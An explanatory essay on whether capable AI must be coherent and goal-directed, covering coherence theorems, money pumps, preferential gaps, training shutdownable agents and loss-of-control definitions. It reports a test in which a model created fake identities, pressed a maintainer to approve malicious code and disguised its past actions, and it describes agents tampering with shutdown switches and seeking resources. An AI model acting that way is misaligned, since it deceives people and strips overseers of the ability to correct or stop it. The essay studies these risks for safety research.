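# Agency, coherence and intelligence in advanced AI, and how much useful work can be done before loss of control

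## What agency, coherence and intelligence mean here

Arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often treat agency, coherence and intelligence as properties that come together. The best-known argument is roughly that developers build a superintelligence, a system that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, with a goal slightly different from the one they intended. Because the system pursues that goal consistently and persistently, it eventually pushes aside the people who might have corrected it. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, pointed out that this argument depends on a premise its proponents rarely state. They assume that a superintelligent machine will also be "supercoherent", meaning that its behaviour will look more like the pursuit of one well-defined goal than the behaviour of any person or human institution does.

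The premise may be true, but it is not obvious. One can imagine a machine that excels at any task it is given but has no goals of its own, or has several half-formed goals that conflict. If developers can build such machines, people might get a great deal of work out of them before any AI is able to take control, including research on how to keep later, stronger systems safe. The question is whether a very capable AI must persistently pursue goals and have consistent preferences, and what follows for its safe use if it need not. Much of the disagreement comes from writers using the same words for different things.

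### Capability, agency and goals

Capability, or intelligence, is how well a system can do tasks across many domains when someone directs it to. This definition doesn't cover what the system does when nobody is directing it.

Agency is the degree to which a system acts on its own towards outcomes, planning and adapting. Companies use the term more loosely. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's description of agents, which stresses independent completion of a user's tasks, with Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and choice of tools. Most researchers now treat agency as a matter of degree, with several components. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades four systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect the surroundings), goal complexity and generality (the range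 of things a system can do). A Waymo self-driving car scored higher than ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, on autonomy (4 against 2) but lower on generality (2 against 3). Generality fits better under capability, because counting it as part of agency would settle by definition some of what is in dispute.

Goal-directedness is the part of agency that involves steering towards a particular outcome despite changes and obstacles. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a chess program that moves reliably towards checkmate whatever the opponent does. We can call the program goal-directed without assuming that it "wants" to win.

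Competence is different from goal-directedness, which Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) define in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities for a given goal. They had language models build towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only imprecisely. Most of the models estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in building a tower, often because they took too few measurements. So a system can fail at something it is able to do because it does not use its abilities. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better.

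In those tests, the goal came from the instructions. A standing goal is an outcome that a system pursues across tasks and contexts, whether or not anyone asked it to. The chess program is strongly goal-directed during a game but has no standing goal, because it does nothing between games to help it win the next one. The argument about superintelligence usually assumes standing goals, and showing that a system is goal-directed within a task isn't enough to show that it has them.

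### Four things that go by the name of coherence

To test the link between intelligence and coherence, Sohl-Dickstein asked colleagues to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and machine-learning models. Some ranked them by intelligence and others by coherence. The instructions described coherence in three ways: how well one fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being a "hot mess" that undermines itself. An entity can meet one of these descriptions without meeting the others. For example, someone with a large and complicated set of values may fit a simple goal badly but waste very little effort working against themselves. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein suspected that they had interpreted the question differently,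 and the term can refer to at least four distinct properties.

**Consistent preferences.** An agent's preferences are coherent if it can compare any two options, it never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and a single utility function can represent its choices when outcomes are uncertain. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A coherent agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by probability.

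Suppose an agent can have $40 for certain, or toss a coin for $100 or nothing. If its utility equals the amount of money, the sure payment is worth 40 and the toss is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, so it tosses. If its utility is the square root of the amount, so that each further dollar adds less, the sure payment is worth about 6.3 and the toss is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so it takes the $40. Both agents are expected utility maximisers. The theory allows either choice, but it requires each agent's choices to be consistent with one another. Suppose both chances of winning are now a tenth of what they were, so the agent chooses between a 10% chance of $40 and a 5% chance of $100. For the second agent these are worth about 0.63 and 0.5, so it must again choose the $40. An agent that took the sure $40 in the first case and the chance of $100 in the second could not be maximising the expectation of any utility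 function over money, because dividing two numbers by ten never changes which is larger.

An expected utility maximiser is any agent whose choices fit this pattern. The agent does not have to calculate anything internally or be ambitious. For example, an agent that assigns its highest utility to sitting still would qualify.

**Coherence over time** means keeping the many steps of a long task directed at the same end. Lassiter and Bent list a similar property, "temporal coherence", as one of five dimensions of agency, and define it as maintaining logical consistency across memory, context and intent. Coherence matters most in long-horizon tasks, which need many dependent steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of such tasks by how long they take a human expert, then estimates how an AI agent's chance of success changes with that length. This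 measure reflects capability as well as coherence, because longer tasks also tend to contain harder steps.

**Consistent errors.** *The Hot Mess of AI*, a follow-up to Sohl-Dickstein's essay, defines incoherence as the fraction of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts rather than from a consistent mistake. This error-incoherence is zero for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and high for one whose wrong answers scatter around the right one. Unlike most of the other definitions, this one can be measured, but it differs from the everyday meaning of the word. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a rock would count as extremely coherent, as would a broken model that gives one answer to everything. The fraction also doesn't measure how large the errors are, so a model that is almost always right can score as highly incoherent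 if its few errors are inconsistent.

A system can also be coherent in the sense that its parts work well together. Relative coherence compares how well the parts work together with how well the same parts could work together after small rearrangements. Absolute coherence is how much the system manages to put together at all. A student who crams a chapter of theorems can solve exercises they couldn't solve the day before, but the new knowledge connects poorly with the old. The student has become more capable and, in the relative sense, less coherent. Growth of this kind is common, which explains why people can sincerely report that smarter things are less coherent without saying much about what those things can bring about.

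### Six systems compared

The definitions are easier to assess when applied to particular cases. The entries below are rough judgements, and only the one on the nematode's preferences is based on direct experiments.

| System | Capability | Agency | Consistent preferences | Steadiness over a long task | Consistent errors | Parts working together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Almost none | Almost none | Perfect, over one trivial choice | No real task to test it | Very high | Good; hardly any parts |
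| Chess engine | Superhuman in one game, nil elsewhere | Low outside the game | High | High for the length of a game | High with fixed settings | Good |
| Nematode | Low | Moderate: finds food, escapes danger | Mostly high, with some cycles | Moderate | Unclear | Good |
| Chatbot answering one question | High and broad | Low | Uncertain | Barely needed | Varies with the question | Uncertain |
| Coding agent working for a day | High and broad | High within the task | Uncertain | High, or the work fails | Varies with the task | Fair |
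| Large company | Very high | High | Doubtful | High, over years | Mixed | Relatively poor, absolutely very high |

The thermostat ranks first for consistent preferences and last for capability, which is a reason to be wary of inferring intelligence from consistency. Experiments on the nematode *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, support the same caution. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) offered single worms two kinds of bacteria in varying proportions and recorded how much of each they ate. The worms' choices met the standard economic test for maximising a utility function. The test covers only choices without risk, so it does not show that the worms maximise expected utility. Katzen and colleagues stress that such consistency neither requires nor demonstrates reasoning.

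Worms look less consistent in a different task. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019), Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues compared 28 options, mostly smells and salts at various strengths, in 378 pairings. They found a true cycle, in which worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. In principle, an agent with such a cycle is open to a money pump, a series of trades that it would accept one by one but that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. Full cycles made up only about 3% of the 243 mixed triplets that could be classified with statistical confidence. Even in a very simple animal, preference coherence is a matter of degree and depends on the options available.

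The chatbot and the coding agent may be the same model. When it is given tools, a memory and a day to work, its agency rises sharply while its underlying capability hardly changes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that, for AI systems generally, a single model's profile can vary hugely with its surroundings and tools. Developers can therefore choose, to some extent, how much agency a system has.

Companies are the hardest case. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reviews the philosopher Peter French's argument that a company is an agent in its own right, because its organisation chart and decision rules turn the intentions of many people into a corporate decision. Velasquez objected that actions always originate in the members, and that people ascribe intentions to the company only "as if" it had them. This dispute matters less than it seems for predicting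 what a company will do. A company of 100,000 people duplicates projects and lets departments work against each other in ways that a company of ten does not, but it can still bring a new aircraft to market. Competitors therefore have reason to care about its absolute coherence, and should take very little comfort from its being more disordered than a small company.

### Instrumental convergence and loss of control

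Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. A system told to cure a disease and one told to maximise a company's sales would both do better with more computing power, and both would fail if switched off halfway. The claim is about what goals give an agent reason to do, so how well it predicts behaviour depends on the agent and the goal. A goal that expires in ten minutes gives little reason to acquire a data centre. Still, an assigned task can be enough to produce some of this behaviour. Fourie cites a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, about Anthropic's Mythos 5. While pursuing its assigned goal in a cyber-security test, the model created fake identities, tried to manipulate a software maintainer into approving malicious code and, when challenged,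 altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, but it is not evidence that the model has a goal that persists beyond the task.

People fear that such behaviour on a large scale could lead to loss of control, in which they can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their wishes. Definitions vary. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found that official documents disagree even on whether control, once lost, must be hard to regain. It proposed a scale that runs from deviations that are easy to contain, through damage that people can contain only at great cost, to human extinction. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, uses the term only when AIs that have "gone rogue" become the dominant actors on the planet, and does not count power that people hand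 over voluntarily. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and concludes that people can lose some of it to systems far below superintelligence. That definition is reasonable, but too broad to mark the point at which useful work with AI would have to stop. Whether people can still correct, stop or replace the systems is a better test of that. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), evidence of AI capabilities that could undermine control was growing by August 2026, but those capabilities were still insufficient for an actual loss of control.

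### How tightly the properties might be connected

The "useful range" is the range of capability levels at which AI can do the work people want from it but cannot yet take control. Its width depends partly on how capability, agency and coherence are related, and there are broadly three positions on this.

Some argue that the connection is logical. An agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources by its own standards, so a sufficiently capable agent will have removed the inconsistencies and will behave like an expected utility maximiser with lasting goals. The worms and companies above do not refute this, because the claim is only about very capable agents. If this claim is right, the useful range of capability is narrow, because systems good enough to do the most valuable safety research would be close to having persistent goals of their own, and people would need to get those goals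 right before relying on the work.

A more common view today attributes the connection to training and commercial incentives. A highly intelligent system without goals is logically possible, but customers pay for systems that finish long jobs unattended, so developers train systems to do that. *The AI Risk Spectrum* states a strong form of this view, that tools evolve towards agency because complex real-world tasks require autonomous optimisation under uncertainty. On this view, the useful range exists and developers partly control how wide it is. They could widen it by giving systems short tasks and limited powers, but this would somewhat reduce speed and profit, and competition would keep pushing them towards longer tasks and broader powers.

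On the third view, the properties are only loosely connected, even under ordinary commercial pressure. Capability can keep growing while standing goals stay weak or never form, and failures look more like industrial accidents (Sohl-Dickstein's comparison) than deliberate plots. The useful range would then be wide and could include much of the research needed to make stronger systems safe. Carlsmith lists several ways to get the benefits of superintelligence without the most worrying kinds of agents, including using systems with little agency, systems with uneven abilities, and agents that care only about the short term.

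A loose connection between intelligence and coherence does not guarantee safety, however. Sohl-Dickstein notes that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. If capability triples while that fraction falls from 0.9 to 0.5, effectiveness still rises by two thirds.

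## Exploitation and the case for a consistent utility function

The view that intelligence and consistent preferences are logically connected rests mainly on an argument about exploitation. It has three steps:

1. An agent that does not maximise expected utility is exploitable, meaning that it is open to a money pump.
2. Advanced AI will not be exploitable.
3. So advanced AI will behave as if it maximises expected utility.

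The argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who claimed in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) that systems able to improve themselves would converge on the kind of decision-making that John von Neumann had described in economics. He expected them to develop drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave a fuller version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He describes a large family of "coherence theorems" that, in his view, all support treating an agent as having a consistent utility function if it never defeats its own purposes. If the argument works, we can predict something important about future AI without knowing how people will build it.

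### The four axioms

In the 1940s von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses as if it maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The axioms concern lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery that assigns it probability 1.

- **Completeness.** For any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X, or both (in which case it is indifferent).
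- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance *p* of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance *p* of Y (and otherwise Z), for any Z and any *p* above 0 and below 1.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

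The agent in the last section violates independence because it took a sure $40 over a coin toss for $100 but preferred a 5% chance of $100 to a 10% chance of $40. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives an example of someone who violates continuity. This person prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar.

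Nothing in the axioms mentions exploitation. To get from one to the other, people use money pumps.

### How a money pump works

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it likes. It starts with A. It pays $1 to swap A for C, $1 to swap C for B, and $1 to swap B for A. It now has what it started with, is $3 poorer, and would make the same trades again. An agent with circular preferences can also incur losses without anyone exploiting it. Yudkowsky borrows an example from Omohundro about a person who would rather be in Berkeley than San Francisco, in San Jose than Berkeley, and in San Francisco than San Jose, and who will therefore waste a lot of time on taxi rides.

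An intelligent agent might avoid the pump if it knows all three offers in advance, because it can reason backwards from the last one. It knows that once it holds B it will pay to get A back, so accepting B means ending up with A and less money. It prefers C to that outcome, so it makes the first swap, refuses the second and keeps C.

Gustafsson shows that, with a different order of offers, this kind of foresight leads the agent to pay. The agent again starts with A. It can pay a small sum at once to keep A and end the offers. If it refuses, it can swap A for B, and if it refuses that too, it can swap A for C. Reasoning backwards, the agent sees that it would take C at the last step, because it prefers C to A. The middle step is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. So the first step is a choice between B and keeping A for the small sum. It prefers A to B by more than that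 sum, so it pays, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

A similar trick works on the agent that violates independence. Suppose the agent has a ticket with a 10% chance of reaching a coin toss for $100, and knows that if it gets that far, someone will offer it $40 instead of the toss. It knows it would take the $40, so the ticket amounts to a 10% chance of $40, which it likes less than the 5% chance of $100 it would have without the offer. It will therefore pay a penny now to have the later offer withdrawn, even though it could refuse the offer for free.

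These are good arguments against cyclic preferences and this violation of independence. Continuity is harder to defend, because Gustafsson found only what he calls "almost" a money-pump argument for it. In that argument, the agent pays a fixed sum to change its prospects by an arbitrarily small probability, which may be foolish but is not a guaranteed loss.

### Thornley's objection

The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the first step of the argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI safety had cited theorems to support the claim that any agent which does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. A strategy is "dominated" if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley went through the cited theorems and concluded that none of them shows what those writers claimed.

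| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that meet certain axioms fit expected utility | No connection to dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the rules of probability expose an agent to sure losses on bets | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | No connection to preferences or losses |
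| Complete class theorem | Undominated policies maximise expected utility under some set of probabilities | It takes complete and transitive preferences for granted |

The complete class theorem comes closest to making the case for a consistent utility function, but it has an important gap in that it does not apply to agents with incomplete preferences. The money pump arguments have the same weakness, because Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms, in the forms that expected utility theory needs, assume completeness. Thornley also criticises Omohundro for overlooking completeness and so treating the absence of cycles as full transitivity.

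Completeness requires more than the ability to choose, since an agent faced with two options has to choose something even if it prefers neither. It rules out preferential gaps, where an agent has no preference between two options and still has none after a small improvement to one of them. For example, a person may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. Completeness does allow indifference, where a small improvement is enough to create a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills each will prefer whichever pot gets an extra bill.

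A gap seems to invite its own money pump. Call the egg A, the egg minus one dollar A-minus, and the album B. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but has no preference between A and B or between A-minus and B. It starts with A and faces two offers that it knows about in advance:

- It can keep A, or swap it for B.
- If it has taken B, it can keep B, or swap it for A-minus.

The agent's preferences allow both swaps but don't require either, so it might not make both. If it does, it ends up with A-minus when it could have had A. Thornley points out that the agent can rule out this loss by never choosing an option that it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. Having given up A, it will refuse A-minus and keep B, which by its own standards is no worse than A.

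Thornley proves that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards. Suppose the agent gave up A for a later choice between B and C. The policy could make the agent act against its preferences only by ruling out B as worse than A when the agent liked C even less than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent with foresight would never have given up A for a choice between two worse things.

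### Replies from defenders of the argument

Some replies concerned the title. Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, commented that the theorems exist and plainly bear on coherence. He compared the title to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions do not always hold. His complaint about the title is fair, but it does not supply the missing theorem. Thornley and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, eventually agreed on the more careful statement that an agent with complete preferences that avoids dominated strategies must look like an expected utility maximiser. The remaining dispute is whether advanced AI will have complete preferences.

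Habryka thought a powerful and economically useful system would have complete preferences, and challenged Thornley to describe a sensible situation in which it wouldn't. Jan Kulveit, also an AI safety researcher, replied that complete preferences are the stranger assumption, because working out a preference takes computation and so no real agent has preferences about everything. Another commenter suggested a system trained to take a default action in unfamiliar circumstances, whatever trade someone offers it. These examples show that a useful system can have incomplete preferences, but not that its preferences would stay incomplete as it became more capable.

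Yudkowsky replied in the comments that completing the proof was easy. He argued that when an agent cannot compare two goods, an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction advances the money pump, because the agent will not object. But an agent that follows Thornley's policy does object when the swap would complete a loss. Yudkowsky also pressed Thornley for a concrete example of something that steers the future powerfully and is incoherent, yet is not dominated. He said a rock also escapes domination, but only because it wants nothing. Thornley offered the agent above, which can still have a gap between A and B however powerful it is.

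A better version of this reply is that incomplete preferences may not show in behaviour. As the agent turns down more options, its policy rules out more choices, and it acts more and more like an agent with complete preferences. Thornley accepts this, but says the process may take a very long time or never finish. Until then, an observer can detect a gap in the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent picks A over B, later trades A for B, and then refuses to trade B for A plus a dollar. If we know that it prefers A plus a dollar to A, indifference between A and B cannot explain the refusal.

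Gustafsson's challenge goes deeper, because he has a pump that appears to force the loss. The agent holds A and has gaps between every version of A and every version of B. At each step it can accept an offer and stop, or continue:

- Step 1: accept A with a small cost, or continue.
- Step 2: accept A with a larger cost, or continue.
- Step 3: accept B, or continue.
- Step 4: accept B with a small cost, or keep A for free.

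At step 4 the agent might take either option. A cautious agent therefore stops at step 3 with B, because continuing might give it a worse B and cannot give it anything it prefers to B. At step 2 it might accept the larger cost or go on to get B. So at step 1 it pays the small cost, because continuing risks the larger one and again offers nothing it prefers, and it ends up paying for something it could have kept without paying.

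Thornley's policy blocks this pump too. Once the agent has refused the small cost, it will never accept the larger one, and once it has refused B, it will never accept a worse B. This makes it safe to decline every offer. Gustafsson accepts that a policy of this kind, which he calls the Conservative Approach, would defeat his pump if rationality required it. He objects that rationality does not require it, because what is rational now should depend only on what the agent can still get. B is no longer available at step 4, so the earlier chance to take it is a sunk cost that should not affect the agent's choice.

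This may well be right about rationality. But the argument about AI is a prediction, and to answer it Thornley only has to claim that an advanced system might remember what it has turned down and act on that. Being capable does not seem to prevent this. Gustafsson replied that wanting to avoid money pumps cannot by itself explain why an agent would adopt this policy, because completing its preferences would work equally well. That is true, but it still gives an agent two ways to avoid exploitation, and the argument about AI depends on completing its preferences being the only way.

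### Would a capable agent close its own gaps?

An agent that avoids losses can still miss gains. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had earlier proposed that an agent with gaps in its preferences should trade only when it strictly prefers what it would receive. Suppose such an agent has a gap between A and B, and could swap A for B and then B for an improved A. Thornley notes that it would refuse the first swap and miss the improvement.

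In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell use missed gains of this kind to argue against incomplete preferences. They model an agent with such preferences as a committee whose members each have a consistent utility function and a veto. The committee prefers one option to another only when no member objects. Wentworth had once thought such committees might be a good model of capable agents, but he and Lorell argue that the members would have reason to strike bargains that turn the committee into a single utility maximiser.

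For example, a committee might have two members, one concerned with speed and the other with reliability. One change to their project would be worth +3 to the first member and −1 to the second, and another would be worth −1 to the first and +3 to the second. If they vote on each change separately, one member will veto it. If they agree in advance to accept both, each gains 2. They should agree even if only one of the changes will come up and each is equally likely, because each member then expects to gain (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1. Once they have made enough agreements like this, the committee trades speed against reliability at a steady rate, and its preferences no longer have gaps.

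This is a stronger argument for completeness than the money pumps because it gives the agent a positive reason to change, but it needs more assumptions. The agent must be able to anticipate roughly which opportunities will arise and commit to a policy for them. It also has reason to close only the gaps in its preferences that leave it worse off. An agent could therefore become consistent about the trade-offs it often faces and keep its gaps elsewhere.

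### Will advanced AI avoid exploitation at all?

Even if a theorem perfectly connected exploitability to expected utility, the second step of the argument would still need defending. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro, points out that an AI being exploitable does not directly imply that anything will drive it to become an expected utility maximiser. The usual defence is that being exploitable is a form of incompetence, and that developers, markets and eventually AI systems themselves will push hard to make AI competent.

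Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives several reasons for doubt. Companies compete hard, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when every member's preferences are consistent. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. In principle, someone could exploit this cycle to extract money from the board. Boards have kept majority voting anyway, presumably because such exploitation is rare or because the advantages of voting outweigh the risk.

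The benefits of being unexploitable are also smaller than they look. Having exploitable preferences does an agent little harm unless someone knows about them, wants to take advantage and can offer the right trades. People who want to take advantage of others usually lie, threaten, or use information the other side lacks, and seldom bother with cyclic preferences. An AI with perfectly consistent preferences would still be vulnerable to these more common tactics.

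Making preferences consistent also has drawbacks. It takes effort that could go towards something else, such as understanding financial markets. Maximising expected utility exactly over a detailed model of the world is also computationally intractable. And if an AI with cyclic preferences helps to build a successor without the cycle, it must give the successor at least one preference that conflicts with its own. The successor may then use resources for something the original AI did not want.

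Bales concludes that AI will probably not be immune to exploitation in general. He makes the weaker claim that pressure for competence will push AI towards behaving like an expected utility maximiser, especially in situations it meets often or where exploitation is a serious risk. He is less sceptical than Thornley about completeness, and suspects that the exploitation argument for that axiom works when the aim is only to model how AI will behave.

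Defenders of the original argument can accept much of this. Yudkowsky allowed that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but added that it may still make sense for us to treat a powerful AI as coherent if it goes in circles in ways too subtle for people to notice. Lauro Langosco, another commenter on Thornley's post, said the standard prediction is only that AI will be coherent enough that people cannot rely on its incoherence to shut it down. That prediction is reasonable, but no theorem supports it. Whether it holds depends on how strong the pressures towards coherence are and which inconsistencies they remove. Even full consistency would not settle what the AI wants, since, as Shah has argued, an expected utility maximiser need not pursue goals in any ordinary sense.

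### Using gaps to make AI easier to shut down

If preferential gaps can survive in a capable agent, developers might train them in deliberately. Thornley has proposed doing this so that AI systems will not resist being switched off. The agent would have ordinary preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but a preferential gap between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths. A gap can persist despite a small advantage to running longer, whereas any such advantage would make a merely indifferent agent prefer to run longer.

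Suppose an agent collects coins, and there is a 50% chance that someone will switch it off early. It collects 3 coins if that happens and 6 otherwise. It can spend 1 coin to tamper with the switch, which reduces the chance of an early shutdown to 10%.

| | Coins if switched off early | Coins if not | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 3 | 6 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5 |
| Tamper with the switch | 2 | 5 | 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7 |

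An agent that maximises expected coins will tamper. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length, and tampering leaves it with one coin fewer in both short and long runs. Tampering also makes a long run more likely, but the agent does not prefer long runs to short ones. To get this result, Thornley adds a principle for choices under uncertainty: the agent avoids any option that does worse no matter when shutdown comes. The agent still has reason to collect coins efficiently in the time it has.

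Thornley and several colleagues tested a way of training such agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). Their agents moved around small grids, collecting coins and choosing whether to press a button that delayed shutdown. The agents played each grid many times, and the reward for a run shrank if the agent had already chosen runs of that length. To earn the most reward, an agent therefore had to vary the length at random and collect as many coins as each length allowed. The agents learned to do both, whereas agents trained in the usual way settled on whichever length brought the most coins.

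These agents were very simple, and their random choices between short and long runs in a grid are only indirect evidence of a preferential gap. A capable system might learn to vary its run lengths during training and still care about staying on in other circumstances. Wentworth and Lorell's argument also threatens the design, because an agent with reason to close its gaps might close the one that keeps it from resisting shutdown. That depends on what the agent would gain from closing it, so developers would need to check that the gap is still there as they make the agent more capable and give it more room to plan.

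## From a utility function to goal-directed behaviour

The usual worry about an advanced AI that maximises the expectation of some utility function is that it will gather resources and resist correction to achieve its goal. In 2018, Rohin Shah argued that this does not follow, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, including behaviour that nobody would describe as pursuing a goal.

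### Shah's argument

Any system perfectly maximises some utility function over histories, where a history is a complete sequence of what the system might observe and do. One such function assigns a utility of 1 to the history in which the system does what it actually does, and 0 to every other.

For example, suppose a robot can twitch left or right once a second. Over three seconds there are eight possible sequences, and the robot happens to twitch left, right, left. If we assign that sequence a utility of 1 and the other seven a utility of 0, the robot has done as well as it could. We could do the same for any sequence it produced.

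The utility has to be assigned to the whole history. One commenter noticed that awarding a point for each action that matches the robot's program can fail. If the program makes the robot roll onto its off switch at the third of ten steps, the robot earns 3 points. It would have earned 9 by avoiding the switch at that step and following the program at the other nine, so it is not maximising points.

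A robot that twitches because a random number generator drives its motors is not trying to twitch. A machine that wanted to twitch as much as possible would have reason to guard its power supply, and this robot won't. Shah's other examples include an agent that always picks the option labelled "A". He thinks such agents could in principle be intelligent, since they might contain an excellent model of the world and never use it to choose an action. He agrees that nobody would build one, but this is a fact about the people who build AI, and no theorem implies it.

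Shah also gives an intuitive reason to doubt that the theorems could imply danger. A superintelligence that could foresee everything with certainty would presumably be at least as dangerous as one that had to guess. But without uncertainty, the axioms about lotteries impose almost no constraints. The theorems would then assume little more than transitive preferences, and it would be very odd if a takeover followed from that.

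The same goes for the claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. Suppose a function is meant to assign 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, but it also assigns 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe. The worst result of this small error is a stubbed toe. Small errors become catastrophic when the function describes a broad goal that the system pursues at the expense of everything the goal leaves out. So anyone who argues that an AI system would be dangerous has to give some reason to expect it to have goals.

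### Restricting the utility function

Most replies accept Shah's construction but object that no real AI would have such a strange utility function. One commenter suggested that utility should depend only on states of the world, meaning snapshots with no record of the agent's actions. This rules out the twitching robot's function. It also makes money pumps a problem again, because an agent that pays $3 to get back to where it started is in a worse state than before.

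However, people care about more than the state of the world at any one moment. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) mentions someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller is back where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted the trip. Shah himself answered that the theorems give no reason to think an AI will care about states. Anyone with a separate reason to expect this already has most of an argument for goal-directedness without the theorems.

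Training may provide that reason. A defender of the original argument commented that developers train AI by grading its results, and that almost any such training would eliminate a preference for going round in circles. This is plausible, and probably the best reason to expect goal-directed AI, but it is a claim about how people build AI. As another commenter replied, the coherence arguments apply only once a system cares about outcomes. Shah has moved towards expecting powerful systems to be goal-directed, because he now thinks deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by rewarding it for good results, is more likely to produce them.

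The AI safety researcher Alex Turner proved that if we assign rewards to states at random, most far-sighted agents do best by steering towards positions that keep more final outcomes within reach. Some reward functions make twitching optimal, but they are unusual. However, these theorems describe optimal agents, and developers do not choose rewards at random.

A different restriction is to count only utility functions that make behaviour easier to predict. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, compares two programs that predict the twitching robot. One prints "twitch" repeatedly. The other models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the one that scores highest on the robot's supposed utility function. The second program is much longer and predicts no better. A chess program, however, is usually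 easier to predict by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code by hand. On this view, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it well treats it as a maximiser.

Shah replied that, as an argument for danger, this would also apply to harmless things. Many of his relatives have no better model of their laptops than that the laptops are pursuing some goal, but they need not fear a takeover. A mouse is also goal-directed and not very dangerous. Another commenter objected that we would need to know how a new AI behaves before we could tell whether a maximiser is the best model of it, and by then we could check directly whether it deceives people. Fernandez's proposal is still a good account of what separates the chess program from the robot, but we can't use it to predict which of them a future AI will resemble.

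### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, accepts that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour. She replies that predictions about AI depend on probabilities, so coherence arguments can matter if they show that some behaviour is more likely, even if they rule nothing out. She also points out that a system's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour.

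Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a version that adds morning classes, and finally accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that is worse than the $5 one. An observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. If it instead has three simpler preferences, for its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then it has reason by its own standards to change, and its developers have reason to change it. Competition from more consistent systems could also push it to change.

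Grace thinks such changes would usually make a system more goal-directed. If an agent wavers between valuing a red ball at ten blue balls and at fifteen, it will more likely settle on about twelve than come to want one peculiar sequence of trades. It will then waste less. Similarly, a company that rotates between three chief executives with different plans gets less done than it would under any one of them.

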